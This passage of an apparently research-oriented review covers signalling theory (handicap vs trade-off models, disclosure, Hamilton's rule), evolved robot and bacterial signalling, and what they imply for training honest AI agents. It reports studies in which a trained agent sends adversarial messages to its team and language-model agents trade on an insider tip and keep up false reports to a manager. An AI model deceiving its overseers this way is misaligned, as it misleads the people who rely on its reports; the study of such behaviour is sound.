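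Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved the point for senders whose quality varies continuously. In their model, a sender requests an amount *z* of some resource, which brings it a benefit *B*(*z*). The receiver would prefer to give a sender of that quality the amount *ẑ*, and the sender would like more. Honesty requires some other effect of the request on the sender's fitness, which they call the trade-off function *T*. When benefits and trade-offs add up, it must take this form near the honest request:

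*T* = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The second term cancels the sender's incentive to seek a little more than *ẑ*. The third makes any small departure from *ẑ* a loss, as long as *ε* is positive. The first term, *D*, is the effect of signalling on an honest sender's fitness, and the conditions for honesty do not restrict it.

For instance, suppose each unit of food is worth 1 to a chick, the parent prefers to give 4 units, and *ε* is 1. The chick's fitness is then 4 + *D* − (*z* − 4)². Asking for 5 units leaves it 1 worse off than asking for 4, whether *D* is −2, 0 or 2. The chick therefore has the same reason to be honest whether begging itself lowers its fitness, has no effect on it or raises it.

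In models such as Grafen's, survival multiplies reproduction, so the terms are not independent. Számadó and colleagues show that even in these models, honest signals can cost the sender nothing or bring a net benefit. Grafen found a positive cost because he also assumed that a stronger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality sender sends no signal and bears no cost. Every sender of higher quality must then bear some cost.

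Penn and Számadó conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. In their view, Grafen's model supports a different idea that Zahavi published in 1977, that males adjust their displays to what they can sustain. Males that do this invest efficiently, whereas the handicap principle requires them to waste something.

The mathematics describes only small departures from an honest equilibrium, so a chick might still gain by asking for forty units instead of five. It also doesn't show that a population would ever become honest.

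Measurements of animals also count against Zahavi. Számadó and colleagues cite work that found begging calls to be much less costly than biologists often assume, and a study in which peacocks with longer trains took off faster than those with shorter ones. The cost of cheating is harder to measure, because no animal cheats in an honest population. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* notes that the relevant cost might appear only if researchers made chicks beg at deceptive levels, and chicks that have eaten enough don't beg of their own accord. Trained agents would pose the same problem. If all the agents were honest, researchers would have to make some of them lie to find out what deters lying.

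The trade-off account also predicts when signals should be dishonest. Számadó and colleagues argue that this happens when good and bad senders face the same trade-off. If producing a warning pattern involves the same trade-off for an edible butterfly as for a poisonous one, the edible butterfly can benefit from the pattern too. Signals should also become less honest when the trade-off disappears. A male that is about to die anyway loses little by displaying more strongly than his condition warrants. Many studies, though not all, have found that animals with poor prospects invest more in sexual signals.

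### The defence of costly signalling

Defenders of costly signalling have given up part of Grafen's conclusion. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, accept that an honest signal can have almost no cost, and ask why some signals are extravagant while others are not. They start from a cue, as when stronger male birds fly best with somewhat longer tails. Suppose this is so, and a male's tail reveals something about him before females notice it. Once females prefer long tails, males gain by growing them beyond the best length for flight.

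How much males exaggerate their tails depends on *β*, the slope of the line relating the best tail length for flight to male quality. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the excess length approaches 1/*β* in high-quality males. If *β* is 2, such a male's tail is half a unit too long, which lowers his fitness by about 12% compared with a male that has an ideal tail and gets the same response from females. If *β* is 0.5, his tail is two units too long, and the loss is 86%. When the slope is steep, faking greatly reduces a weak male's fitness because he has to fly with a tail far from his own ideal, so strong males have little need to exaggerate. When the slope is shallow, weak males can easily copy strong ones, so strong males have to exaggerate much more to stand out. Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that costly signalling theory covers both extravagant signals and those that barely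 reduce fitness, because both are kept honest by the loss of fitness that faking would cause.

*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) explains honest displays without the handicap metaphor, though display still uses resources that a male needs for survival. His fitness depends on survival multiplied by mating success, so he does best by investing in both. Suppose a male divides 10 units of resources between the two, and his fitness is the product of the two amounts. He does best with 5 and 5, for a fitness of 25. A male with 6 units does best with 3 and 3, for a fitness of 9. If he put 5 units into his display to match the stronger male, he would have 1 left for survival and a fitness of only 5. The size of the display is therefore an honest signal of a male's resources, even though neither male is wasting resources to prove anything.

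Both sides now agree that honesty depends on what a cheat would gain and lose, but they still disagree about whether to call this a theory of costly signalling. Zahavi's stronger claim, that a signal is reliable only if it is costly for honest senders, is false. However, the model of Biernaskie and colleagues gives good reason to think that honest senders may bear heavy costs when faking the signal is only slightly harder than sending it honestly.

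### A test with human players

Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the two ideas against each other with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, the computer made half the players signallers and half receivers, and privately told each signaller whether they were high or low quality. The signaller chose one of two abstract symbols, and the receiver saw it and decided whether to hand over a resource. A signaller who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing a low-quality one. Each group played three of the game's nine versions, for 20 rounds each, and players changed roles from round to round.

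The nine versions combined three trade-offs with three prices. In the first trade-off, both symbols cost a given player the same. In the second, one symbol, the strong signal, cost every signaller 1,500 forints more than the other, so nobody could profit from sending it. In the third, the strong signal cost a low-quality player 1,500 more but a high-quality player only 200 more. If receivers believed it, a high-quality player would gain 1,000 by sending it and a low-quality one would lose 300. Separately, the researchers varied whether a high-quality player received 100 forints, paid nothing or paid 100 forints for sending the strong signal. Zahavi's principle predicts honesty only when the high-quality player pays. The trade-off account predicts it whenever the strong signal's extra cost is higher for low-quality players.

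| Version | Honest signals | Receivers followed the signal | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Same extra cost for all | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Higher extra cost for low quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| High-quality player receives 100 | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| High-quality player pays nothing | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| High-quality player pays 100 | 60% | 57% | 52% |

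The top three rows differ far more than chance would explain, and the bottom three do not. Receivers did better than a coin toss only when the extra cost depended on quality. Even then, honesty was far from complete, mainly because high-quality players often failed to send the strong signal. In the last rounds, about 65% of them sent it, while more than 90% of low-quality players avoided it.

The changing roles probably encouraged honesty, since everyone spent some rounds as a receiver and could benefit from a shared code. Defenders of costly signalling can still reply that honesty had what an economist would call a cost. When the strong signal paid a high-quality player 100 forints, the other symbol paid 300, so the player always gave up 200 to be honest. The results refute the claim that honest senders must lose money, but they do not test a signal that pays an honest sender at least as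 much as the alternative.

### Partly honest signals

A signal can carry information even when sending it is too small a burden to keep every sender honest. In the mating game, for example, every high-quality male sends the signal, and some low-quality males bluff by sending it too. Kane and Zollman call this kind of mixture a hybrid equilibrium.

Suppose that a chick in the Sir Philip Sidney game loses only 0.05 by begging and that 30 chicks in every 100 are hungry. At the hybrid equilibrium, all 30 hungry chicks beg, and so do 20 of the 70 well-fed ones, so 60% of beggars are hungry. Feeding a beggar is then worth an average of ½ × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.3 to the parent. The parent also loses 0.3 by feeding it, so it is indifferent, and it feeds one beggar in three. A well-fed chick that begs can therefore expect to gain a third of 0.15, or 0.05, which equals what it loses by begging.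 Begging raises the parent's estimate that a chick is hungry from 30% to 60%, but 40% of beggars are deceiving the parent.

If the penalty for begging rose to 0.10, parents would feed two-thirds of beggars instead of one-third, but 20 well-fed chicks would still beg. That number depends only on what makes a parent indifferent between feeding a beggar and refusing. Deception stops once the penalty passes 0.15. In a training environment with this structure, a small penalty on messages might make receivers more trusting without changing the rate of deception.

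Kane and Zollman simulated natural selection to find out how easily each equilibrium evolves. They randomly drew 1,000 sets of payoffs for which full honesty was an equilibrium and ran each from 1,000 random starting populations. For almost half of these sets, hardly any population became honest. In a corresponding sample of games with lower signal costs, populations reached the hybrid equilibrium much more often.

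They then gave chicks both a low-cost signal and one costly enough to support full honesty. For the vast majority of payoffs, populations were more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium with the low-cost signal than full honesty with the costly one. Full honesty was more likely only when both signals cost very little. The hybrid equilibrium is hard to reach when its signal costs almost nothing, because parents then respond to so few beggars that begging hardly differs from silence. If begging cost 0.01 in the example above, parents would feed one beggar in fifteen.

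These simulations leave out mutation and chance, and their randomly drawn payoffs may not resemble those in nature. Kane and Zollman also say that researchers don't yet know whether hybrid equilibria exist in the wild, where they could easily mistake one for honest signalling with some noise. But the results weaken any argument that training will produce honest agents merely because an honest equilibrium exists, since a partly deceptive one may be easier to reach.

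In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had reinforcement learners play the Sir Philip Sidney game for 500 rounds per run. The sender could stay quiet or send a weak or a strong signal. Under all three sets of payoffs, senders most often learned to stay quiet, in 46% to 83% of runs with the best learning settings. Depending on the payoffs, receivers mostly learned either to keep the resource or to give it away unasked. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game offers no incentive for honest signalling. However, their sender was either always in need or never in need, so its signals could not give the receiver any information about its need. A fair test would vary the sender's need from round to round and let the receiver respond to each signal.

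### Signals that nobody can fake

Maynard Smith and David Harper called a signal an index if a physical link to the quality it signals makes it impossible to fake. Their best-known example is the roar of a red deer stag. Its resonances depend on the dimensions of the stag's vocal tract, so a small stag supposedly cannot sound like a large one.

Számadó and colleagues doubt that physical limits on faking explain much. It is very difficult to tell a stag that cannot fake a deeper roar from one that could but would be worse off if it did. And if a physical limit does prevent faking today, biologists still have to explain why stags have not evolved a way round it. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest one answer, that natural selection favours a tight link between quality and signal because it keeps weak animals from sending signals that would do them more harm than good.

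A receiver needs to know whether it can rely on a signal now. A verifiable signal is one that the receiver can check, or that a sender cannot produce without having the quality it signals. An index is one kind of verifiable signal. For example, if a program reports that it has found the factors of a large number, it can output them, and anyone can multiply them to check. The program doesn't need a reputation for honesty, and it may lose nothing by giving the proof.

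### Disclosure

A sender that cannot fake evidence can still hide it, but in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding it may not help. Suppose a seller knows its product is worth 30, 50 or 100, and buyers consider the three values equally likely. The seller can either say nothing or show, at no cost, a test result that proves the value and cannot be forged. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

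If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, which is 60. The seller with the best product would earn more by showing its result and collecting 100. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has a product worth 30 or 50, and would pay 40. At that price, the middle seller gains by proving that its product is worth 50. That leaves only the worst seller silent, so buyers pay a silent seller 30, which is what the worst seller would get by showing its result.

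Economists call this unravelling. The receiver learns everything even though the two sides have completely opposed interests over the price, and honest senders bear no signalling cost. If bidders in the *Evolving Deception* market could attach their genuine profiles, the fastest firm would have a reason to do so, and a client could start to wonder why the others had not.

The argument depends on three conditions, and the same numbers show what happens without them.

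First, disclosure must be cheap. If the test costs 25, the best seller still nets 75 by taking it, more than the 60 it could get if everyone kept quiet. The middle seller would net only 25, less than buyers pay for even the worst product, so it stays silent. Buyers then pay 40 for an untested product, and the worst seller gets 10 more than it would if they could tell its product from the middle one. Checking can also take the receiver a lot of work, and one reason to have agents debate each other is that a rival then has an incentive to find the evidence.

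Second, receivers must know that the sender has evidence. Suppose half the sellers of each type have never had a test. A silent seller may then have no result to show, and some silent sellers have products worth 100. If the middle and worst sellers with results hide them, the average silent seller's product is worth 52. The middle seller would get only 50 by showing its result, so it stays silent. The worst seller also gets 52, rather than the 30 it would get if buyers knew the truth. Language models often lack information, so an agent that is withholding information can plausibly claim not to have it.

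Third, receivers must draw the right conclusion from silence. If all buyers naively assume that a silent seller has an average product, they pay 60, and both the middle and the worst sellers keep quiet. Even a few naive buyers reward the worst seller. If one buyer in ten pays 60 for silence and the rest pay 30, that seller earns 33 on average without saying anything false. Training the receiver alongside the senders gives it a chance to learn what their silence means.

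## Who is rewarded, the individual or the group

In the Sir Philip Sidney game, the parent and the chick each valued the other's gains and losses half as much as their own. If a well-fed chick had valued its parent's loss in full, it would have gained nothing by begging, and the parent could have trusted it even if begging did the chick no harm. A sender that shares in the receiver's success therefore has less reason to mislead it. Researchers have tested this by varying how much the members of a group have in common, first in robots and then in bacteria.

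### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours altruism, meaning an act that helps another individual at a cost to the one performing it. Such an act spreads if

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the altruist's reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same genes. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings and 0 for strangers.

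Telling others where food is can be altruistic in this sense. If a forager's signal brings newcomers to its patch, they might gain 60 units of food between them while the signaller loses 20 to crowding. Among strangers the rule gives 0 − 20, so selection favours silence. At a relatedness of 0.25 it gives 15 − 20, which is still negative. Selection favours signalling once *r* is above a third, and among clones the rule gives 60 − 20 = 40.

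If selection acts on whole groups, it can also favour the signal among strangers. If a breeder keeps the groups that find the most food and lets all their members reproduce equally, the signaller's loss of 20 doesn't put it behind its companions. Its group has 40 more units, so all the members, including the signaller, are more likely to reproduce.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule with simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it to the other seven members of its group. Across 25 combinations of relatedness (*r*) and cost-to-benefit ratio (*c*/*b*), sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, populations drifted, and on average the robots shared about half of their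 items, as they had at the start. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects, whereas its usual derivation assumes small ones. But the robots shared food rather than information, so they had no way to deceive each other.

### Robots with blue lights

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which simulated robots evolved signals. Ten robots foraged in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it drove onto the paper disc underneath. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for the same time at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food,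 so a robot that attracted others might lose its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot's wheels and light, and 30 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. The genes were random at first, so the robots drove and flashed aimlessly. In each of 500 generations, the researchers tested 100 colonies of ten robots and bred the next generation from either the 200 best robots or every robot in the 20 best colonies. They then filled each new colony with either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. They ran each of the four resulting treatments 20 times, and another 20 times with the blue lights off as a control.

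The table compares each treatment with its control. The sizes of the changes come from Mitri's 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, which reports on the same experiment.

| Colony members | Who reproduced | Where robots lit up | Effect of lights on colony performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | By the food or by the poison | Better |
| Clones | Best robots | By the food or by the poison | Better |
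| Unrelated | Best colonies | By the food or by the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Best robots | Away from the food | 4.7% worse |

The improvements ranged from 7.1% to 16.7%. Among clones in the best colonies, robots in 12 replicates evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided the light. As with the lanterns in Lewis's game, either code could work, but colonies that marked the food scored about a third higher. Colonies that marked the poison were still stuck with their code, because changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined it.

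In the fourth treatment, the robots would have done better without lights. Floreano and colleagues called the signals that evolved there deceptive. Whether or not that is the right word, training clearly produced the signals. The robots began with random behaviour, and the other treatments used the same kind of robot, the same task and the same number of generations, differing only in the composition of the colonies and the choice of which robots reproduced.

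The receivers' behaviour is harder to explain. In 17 of the 20 replicates of the fourth treatment, they were still attracted to blue light, even though robots tended to emit it far from the food. One would expect the receivers to learn to avoid it.

### Why the light never lost its meaning

To explain this, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied the fourth treatment alongside a version in which the robots always flashed at random. Robots that flash at random still reveal where the food is, because as they get better at finding it, more of them gather there and that part of the arena gives off the most blue light. The light starts out as a cue, and selection favours robots that follow it.

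The researchers measured how much this cue revealed. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue light each contained, and recorded the share of the time, *w*, that the food was in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. Their index compares the uncertainty that remains, *H* = −Σ*w* ln *w*, with its maximum of ln 4:

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*)/ln 4.

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the quarters and 1 if the quarter with the food always has the same brightness rank. It measures information rather than honesty. If the food were always in the darkest quarter, the index would also be 1, since a robot could learn to head for the dark.

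When the robots' genes controlled their lights, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16. It would have this value if the food were in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. Robots that lit up at the food now attracted rivals, so selection began to favour those that stayed dark there. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. The index fell sharply but never reached zero.

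One reason is that a crowd of robots at the food still reveals its location when each robot rarely lights up. If eight robots are at the food and each is lit 12% of the time, about one light is on there on average. Two robots elsewhere would have to be lit half the time to match that, and their lights would be scattered across the arena. Following blue light therefore remained slightly useful.

The other reason is that concealment weakens the selection for more concealment. When the light is a good guide to the food, robots follow it closely, and one that lights up while feeding does much worse as a result. Once the light reveals little, few robots follow it closely and lighting up near the food does little harm, so mutations that switch the light on can persist. The benefit of hiding the food depends on what the rest of the population does, much as the benefit of a drongo's false alarms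 depends on true ones. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

The direct evidence for this second explanation is modest. Selection against lighting up near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, as the explanation predicts. But the light remained just as informative, because the robots also foraged better and more of them crowded around the food.

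Given these results, the original experiment seems better described as concealment than as deception. Mitri writes in the thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information. A robot that turns off its light while it feeds is suppressing a cue, and the robots that followed the remaining light were not making a mistake on average. Some flashes far from the food may still have been deceptive signals that drew rivals the wrong way, but the experiments did not measure their effect separately.

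Most robots did about as well as those with the best response to the light, so the 4.7% loss does not show that robots were generally misled. The 2.3% that were strongly attracted to the light or repelled by it scored close to zero. Mitri attributes the colonies' loss to this small group, but these robots alone would lower the average by only about 2%. Smaller losses among the others probably made up the rest.

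### Between strangers and clones

The members of most groups are neither clones nor complete strangers. Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, therefore compared five levels of relatedness, with 30 replicates of each. They always bred from the best individuals, and they built the intermediate levels by mixing clones. For example, in a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, a signal's sender and receiver share a genome in 42 of the 56 possible pairings, so relatedness is 0.75.

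As relatedness rose, the light became a more reliable guide to the food, and the robots found more food. Relatedness made no significant difference to performance among robots that could not see blue light, so it must have affected performance through the signals. Unrelated robots that could see the light sent less reliable signals than those that could not. Robots that could not see the light could not exploit the cue, so there was no selection pressure to remove it.

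The study also found that the amount of signalling is a poor measure of honesty. Robots lit up about equally often at every level of relatedness, but populations of clones that lit up more found more food, while populations of unrelated robots that lit up more found less.

Popat, Pollitt and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling*, ran a similar test on a living organism, the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its cells release signal molecules, and when these build up, the cells produce enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. The buildup indicates that there are enough neighbours to make the enzymes worthwhile. Each cell uses its own resources to make signals and enzymes, but its neighbours share the food, so a cell could save resources by contributing less. It could also send a stronger signal than the number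 of cells justifies, to make its neighbours produce more enzymes.

The researchers grew bacteria in separate tubes, starting each tube with one, two or ten founding clones. After each round, they mixed the contents and used them to start new tubes, continuing for 20 rounds, or about 120 generations. With a single founder, cells that contributed little held back only their own relatives, and their tubes supplied few founders for the next round. With ten founders, such cells could live off their neighbours. Signalling and enzyme production increased with one founder, stayed about the same with two and fell with ten.

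Theory had predicted that signalling would peak at intermediate relatedness, as cells signalled more to exploit their neighbours while responding less themselves. Such a deceptive signal could have benefited the cells sending it, since adding artificial signal to a mixed culture gave a mutant that made no enzymes an even larger advantage over normal cells. Yet no such manipulators evolved, and the cells with ten founders both signalled and responded less. The researchers suggest that this is because cells respond to the signal partly by making more of it, so mutations cannot easily increase signalling while reducing the response.

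Conflict within the group led both the bacteria and the robots to reveal less, as Crawford and Sobel's model would suggest. There is little evidence that either evolved to mislead, but neither had anything like language, and a robot with one light has few ways to signal something false.

### Team reward and shared parameters

Developers of multi-agent systems also choose whom to reward. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) distinguishes systems in which a team shares one reward from those in which each agent receives its own. Another review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), notes that most research on communication between agents has used cooperative ones. Much of what we know about learned communication therefore comes from cooperative settings, where agents in theory have the least reason to deceive.

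*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is an exception. A cooperative team first learned to communicate over a common channel. The researchers then froze the team's policies and trained one self-interested agent to use the same channel. It learned to send adversarial messages that served its own reward against the team's interests. Unlike the robots, its teammates could not learn to ignore it. The result shows that individual reward can select for adversarial communication when receivers rely on a channel and do not adapt, but it may overstate the danger when receivers do adapt.

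Rewarding a team as a whole resembles selection among colonies. Developers often run a whole team on copies of one network, but reinforcement learning treats these copies differently from the way breeding treats clones.

Suppose the forager loses 20 by signaling, and the whole benefit of 60 goes to a single copy of the same policy. Breeding counts both effects, because the success of either copy spreads the same genome. The simple reinforcement learning update described earlier uses only the reward of the agent that acted. If each copy has its own reward, the signal counts as −20 compared with silence, and training makes it less likely. The other copy's 60 reinforces only what that copy did, such as following the signal. With a team reward, the signal counts as +40, and training makes it more likely even if the two agents have separate networks.

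In this kind of training, rewards play the role that relatedness plays in evolution. A developer can also give each agent its own reward plus a fraction *k* of the other's, as some bargaining experiments do. The message then adds 60*k* − 20 to the sender's reward, which is positive when *k* is above a third. This is Hamilton's rule with *k* in place of relatedness, *r*.

In zero-sum self-play, the two players may have identical parameters, but their interests are opposed because whatever one wins, the other loses. In Hamilton's terms, *r* is 1 and *b* equals *c*, so helping the other player gains the pair nothing. Their combined reward would always be zero, so training on it would teach them nothing about how to play. The algorithm must therefore reward each copy for its own result, and it will reinforce a bluff that fools the other copy.

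Team reward also has a drawback, because it does not show which agents contributed. When the robots' lights were off, unrelated robots selected by colony performed worst of the four groups, probably because poor foragers reproduced whenever they had good companions. A developer who uses team reward to encourage honesty may therefore get agents that learn their task more slowly.

Competition between teams can improve communication within them by giving teammates more reason to understand one another. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), agents that competed against a similar team developed a shared language faster and used it more accurately in new situations.

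### Honesty to outsiders

A team's shared reward gives its members no reason to be honest with outsiders. If a false report to a client earns the team 30 and leaves the client 50 worse off, a team reward counts only the 30, just as Hamilton's rule gives no weight to harm done to strangers. The robot colonies never met, so those experiments can't show how an honest colony would treat outsiders. Popat and colleagues injected wax moth larvae with fluid from bacterial cultures and found that fluid from populations with more founders, and so more conflict, killed fewer larvae. The enzymes that cells produce for one another also damage a host, so the most cooperative bacteria were the most harmful. This shows that cooperation within a group can harm those outside it, although the bacteria weren't deceiving their host.

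Language models provide a more direct comparison. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the scenario in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and hid this from its superior. Either a single agent did the task or a team of three split it, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy, and one making the trade and reporting to a manager. Across seven models, single agents traded on the tip in about a third of runs and teams in about two-thirds. Teams also kept up a false account when the manager questioned them in twice as many runs as single agents did.

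Among the runs in which the trade took place, single agents and teams gave a false report about equally often, in roughly nine cases out of ten. Teams deceived more often overall almost entirely because they made the trade more often and so had more to hide. Working in a team seems to have made misconduct more likely without making agents more willing to lie to outsiders about it.

The comparison also measures elicitation, because the models were not trained as teams or rewarded for the team's profits. Dividing the work may have made each agent act as if it were less responsible for the trade, or one agent's recommendation may have led the next to treat the trade as acceptable. To find out whether a shared reward selects for lying to outsiders, researchers would have to train some teams on joint rewards and others on individual ones, then compare what the teams report to the same manager.

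Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. After this training, the share of runs in which a team kept up its deception fell from 62% to 30%, partly because the teams made the improper trade less often. Among single agents, the share fell from 31% to 16%.

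## Poker and hidden-role games: when the rules reward deception

A bidder can in principle win contracts honestly, and robot clones found more food by signalling where it was, but any program that learns to play poker well has to bluff. If a player bets only with strong hands, opponents can fold whenever that player bets. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf go further, since their rules give some players a secret allegiance to conceal. Agents trained on these games unsurprisingly mislead each other, but it is less obvious how training changes the way they do it, and whether an agent that deceives in a game becomes more likely to deceive outside it.

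### Why good players bluff

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and one round of betting remains. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and knows which. The opponent has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can check, in which case both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot, or bet another 100 chips. If the bettor bets, the opponent must either call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot.

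Let *P* be the pot, *B* the bet and *β* the share of bets that are bluffs. An opponent that calls wins *P* + *B* from a bluff and loses *B* to a strong hand. Calling is exactly as good as folding when

*β*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *β*)*B*, which gives *β* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

For a bet the size of the pot, one bet in three should be a bluff. With fewer bluffs, the opponent would do best to fold every time, and with more, to call every time. The opponent's calling rate *c* must likewise leave the bettor indifferent between bluffing and checking with a worthless hand. A bluff wins *P* if the opponent folds and loses *B* if it calls, while checking wins nothing, so

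(1 − *c*)*P* = *cB*, which gives *c* = *P*/(*P* + *B*).

Facing a pot-sized bet, the opponent should call half the time.

Suppose the bettor gets the unbeatable hand in 40 deals out of 100. If it never bluffs, the opponent can fold to every bet, and the bettor wins 40 pots of 100 chips each, or 4,000 chips. If it also bluffs with 20 of its 60 worthless hands, it wins 6,000 whatever the opponent does. An opponent that always folds gives up 60 pots. One that always calls loses 200 chips to each of the 40 strong hands, the pot plus its call, for a total of 8,000, but wins back 2,000 from the 20 bluffs. Bluffing with all 60 worthless hands would be a mistake, because the bettor would win only 2,000 against an opponent that always called.

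Larger bets should be bluffs more often. A bet of half the pot should be a bluff a quarter of the time, and a bet of twice the pot two fifths of the time. As with the begging chicks, the share of deceivers depends on what the receiver stands to win or lose.

The mathematician John von Neumann analysed a version of poker in which each player puts 1 into the pot and receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. According to *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024), if the bet is 2, the same size as the pot, the first player should bet with any number above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the rest. A third of these bets are bluffs, as the formula requires. The first player bluffs with the worst hands because a middling hand has a fair chance of winning if the players compare numbers without betting. The second player should call with any number above 5/9,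 slightly less than half the time. A hand of 1/9 wins one showdown in nine after a check, so the second player has to fold slightly more than half the time before bluffing with that hand is worthwhile.

The calling rate also depends on which hands each player is likely to hold. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) reports that in 100,000 random games with pot-sized bets, the opponent's best calling rate tended to fall as the bettor's likely hands got stronger.

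### How self-play finds the mixture

The most successful poker programs have learned such mixtures through counterfactual regret minimisation, which needs only the rules of the game. An action's regret is how much better it would have done than the program's actual play. As *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) explains, the program plays against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for each action at each decision. In the usual version, it then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, ignoring actions with negative totals.

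In the 100-chip game, suppose the bettor always bets its strong hands and at first bluffs with half of its worthless ones. Bluffs then make up 30 of its 70 bets, or 43%, and on average calling earns the opponent 29 chips more than folding. The opponent's regret for not calling grows, so it calls more often. Bluffing then loses chips, and the bettor's regret for not checking grows until it bluffs less. Now calling loses chips, so the opponent goes back to folding, and bluffing gains chips again. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all the rounds approach one bluff in three bets and one call in two. In any two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most *ε*, neither can gain more than 2*ε* by switching from its average strategy.

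Simpler learners also discover bluffing. In *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009), simulated players adjusted how often they played each card, and bluffing always appeared. The player more willing to take risks bluffed more and won.

These methods showed some years ago that machines can bluff well. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (2019) reports that researchers essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015, and that a program called Libratus decisively beat four top professionals in 2017. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that the proof of convergence covers only two players, and that the method had failed to reach an equilibrium in one small three-player game. In 2019, Libratus's successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables, which showed that self-play can produce excellent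 bluffing without that guarantee.

Language models have mostly acquired their poker skill in other ways. *PokerBench* (2025) tested GPT-4 and several other models on 11,000 situations and found that all of them fell short of optimal play. Fine-tuning on such situations helped markedly, but matches against GPT-4 showed the limits of learning by imitation alone. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that first learned to imitate professional play and then practised on hands from a solver, a program that computes near-optimal strategies. Such a model bluffs largely because its examples contain bluffs. The selection for bluffing happened earlier, when the solver computed how often bluffing is worthwhile. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports expert-level play by language models with neither training nor a solver, so a model may now be able to bluff well without having practised the game.

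### Is a bluff deception?

There is a good case that bluffing in poker isn't deception. An opponent that knows a third of the bets are bluffs has an accurate belief about what a bet means. All the players have agreed to rules that allow bluffing, and nobody has said anything false. The bettor also risks chips on each bluff and loses them if the opponent calls. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) treats bluffing in Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker, as a one-shot use of randomisation. It contrasts this with the deception common in real life, which builds trust over time and then exploits it.

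But a bluff works only when the opponent mistakenly folds a hand that would have won, which it would never do if it could see the bettor's cards. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't prevent this mistake, just as a babbler that is right to flee from a drongo's alarms still loses its food to the false ones. The logarithmic measure of misleading messages also counts the bluff as misleading. The opponent thinks there is a 60% chance that the bettor's hand is worthless before the bet, and a 33% chance after it. If the hand is worthless, the bet has moved the opponent away from the truth, and the measure is log₂(0.33/0.6), or about −0.85 bits.

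A bluff is deceptive even though the bluffer risks chips. If the opponent calls, a player with a strong hand gains 100 from the bet and a player with a worthless hand loses 100. This difference keeps bets partly reliable because it limits how often bluffing can be profitable.

A bluff is therefore a deceptive signal in the functional sense, and training by self-play from a random start clearly selects for bluffing. But a program that bluffs a lot isn't necessarily dishonest in any wider sense. In the 100-chip game, a program that bluffed in fewer than a third of its pot-sized bets would play worse and be no more trustworthy. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies a program called Solly as deceptive. Solly reached elite human level at a reduced form of Liar's Poker through self-play, and tended to bluff more than humans when rebidding. Its developers never called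 it deceptive, and the extra bluffs may just mean that people bluff too little.

### Training agents to play hidden roles

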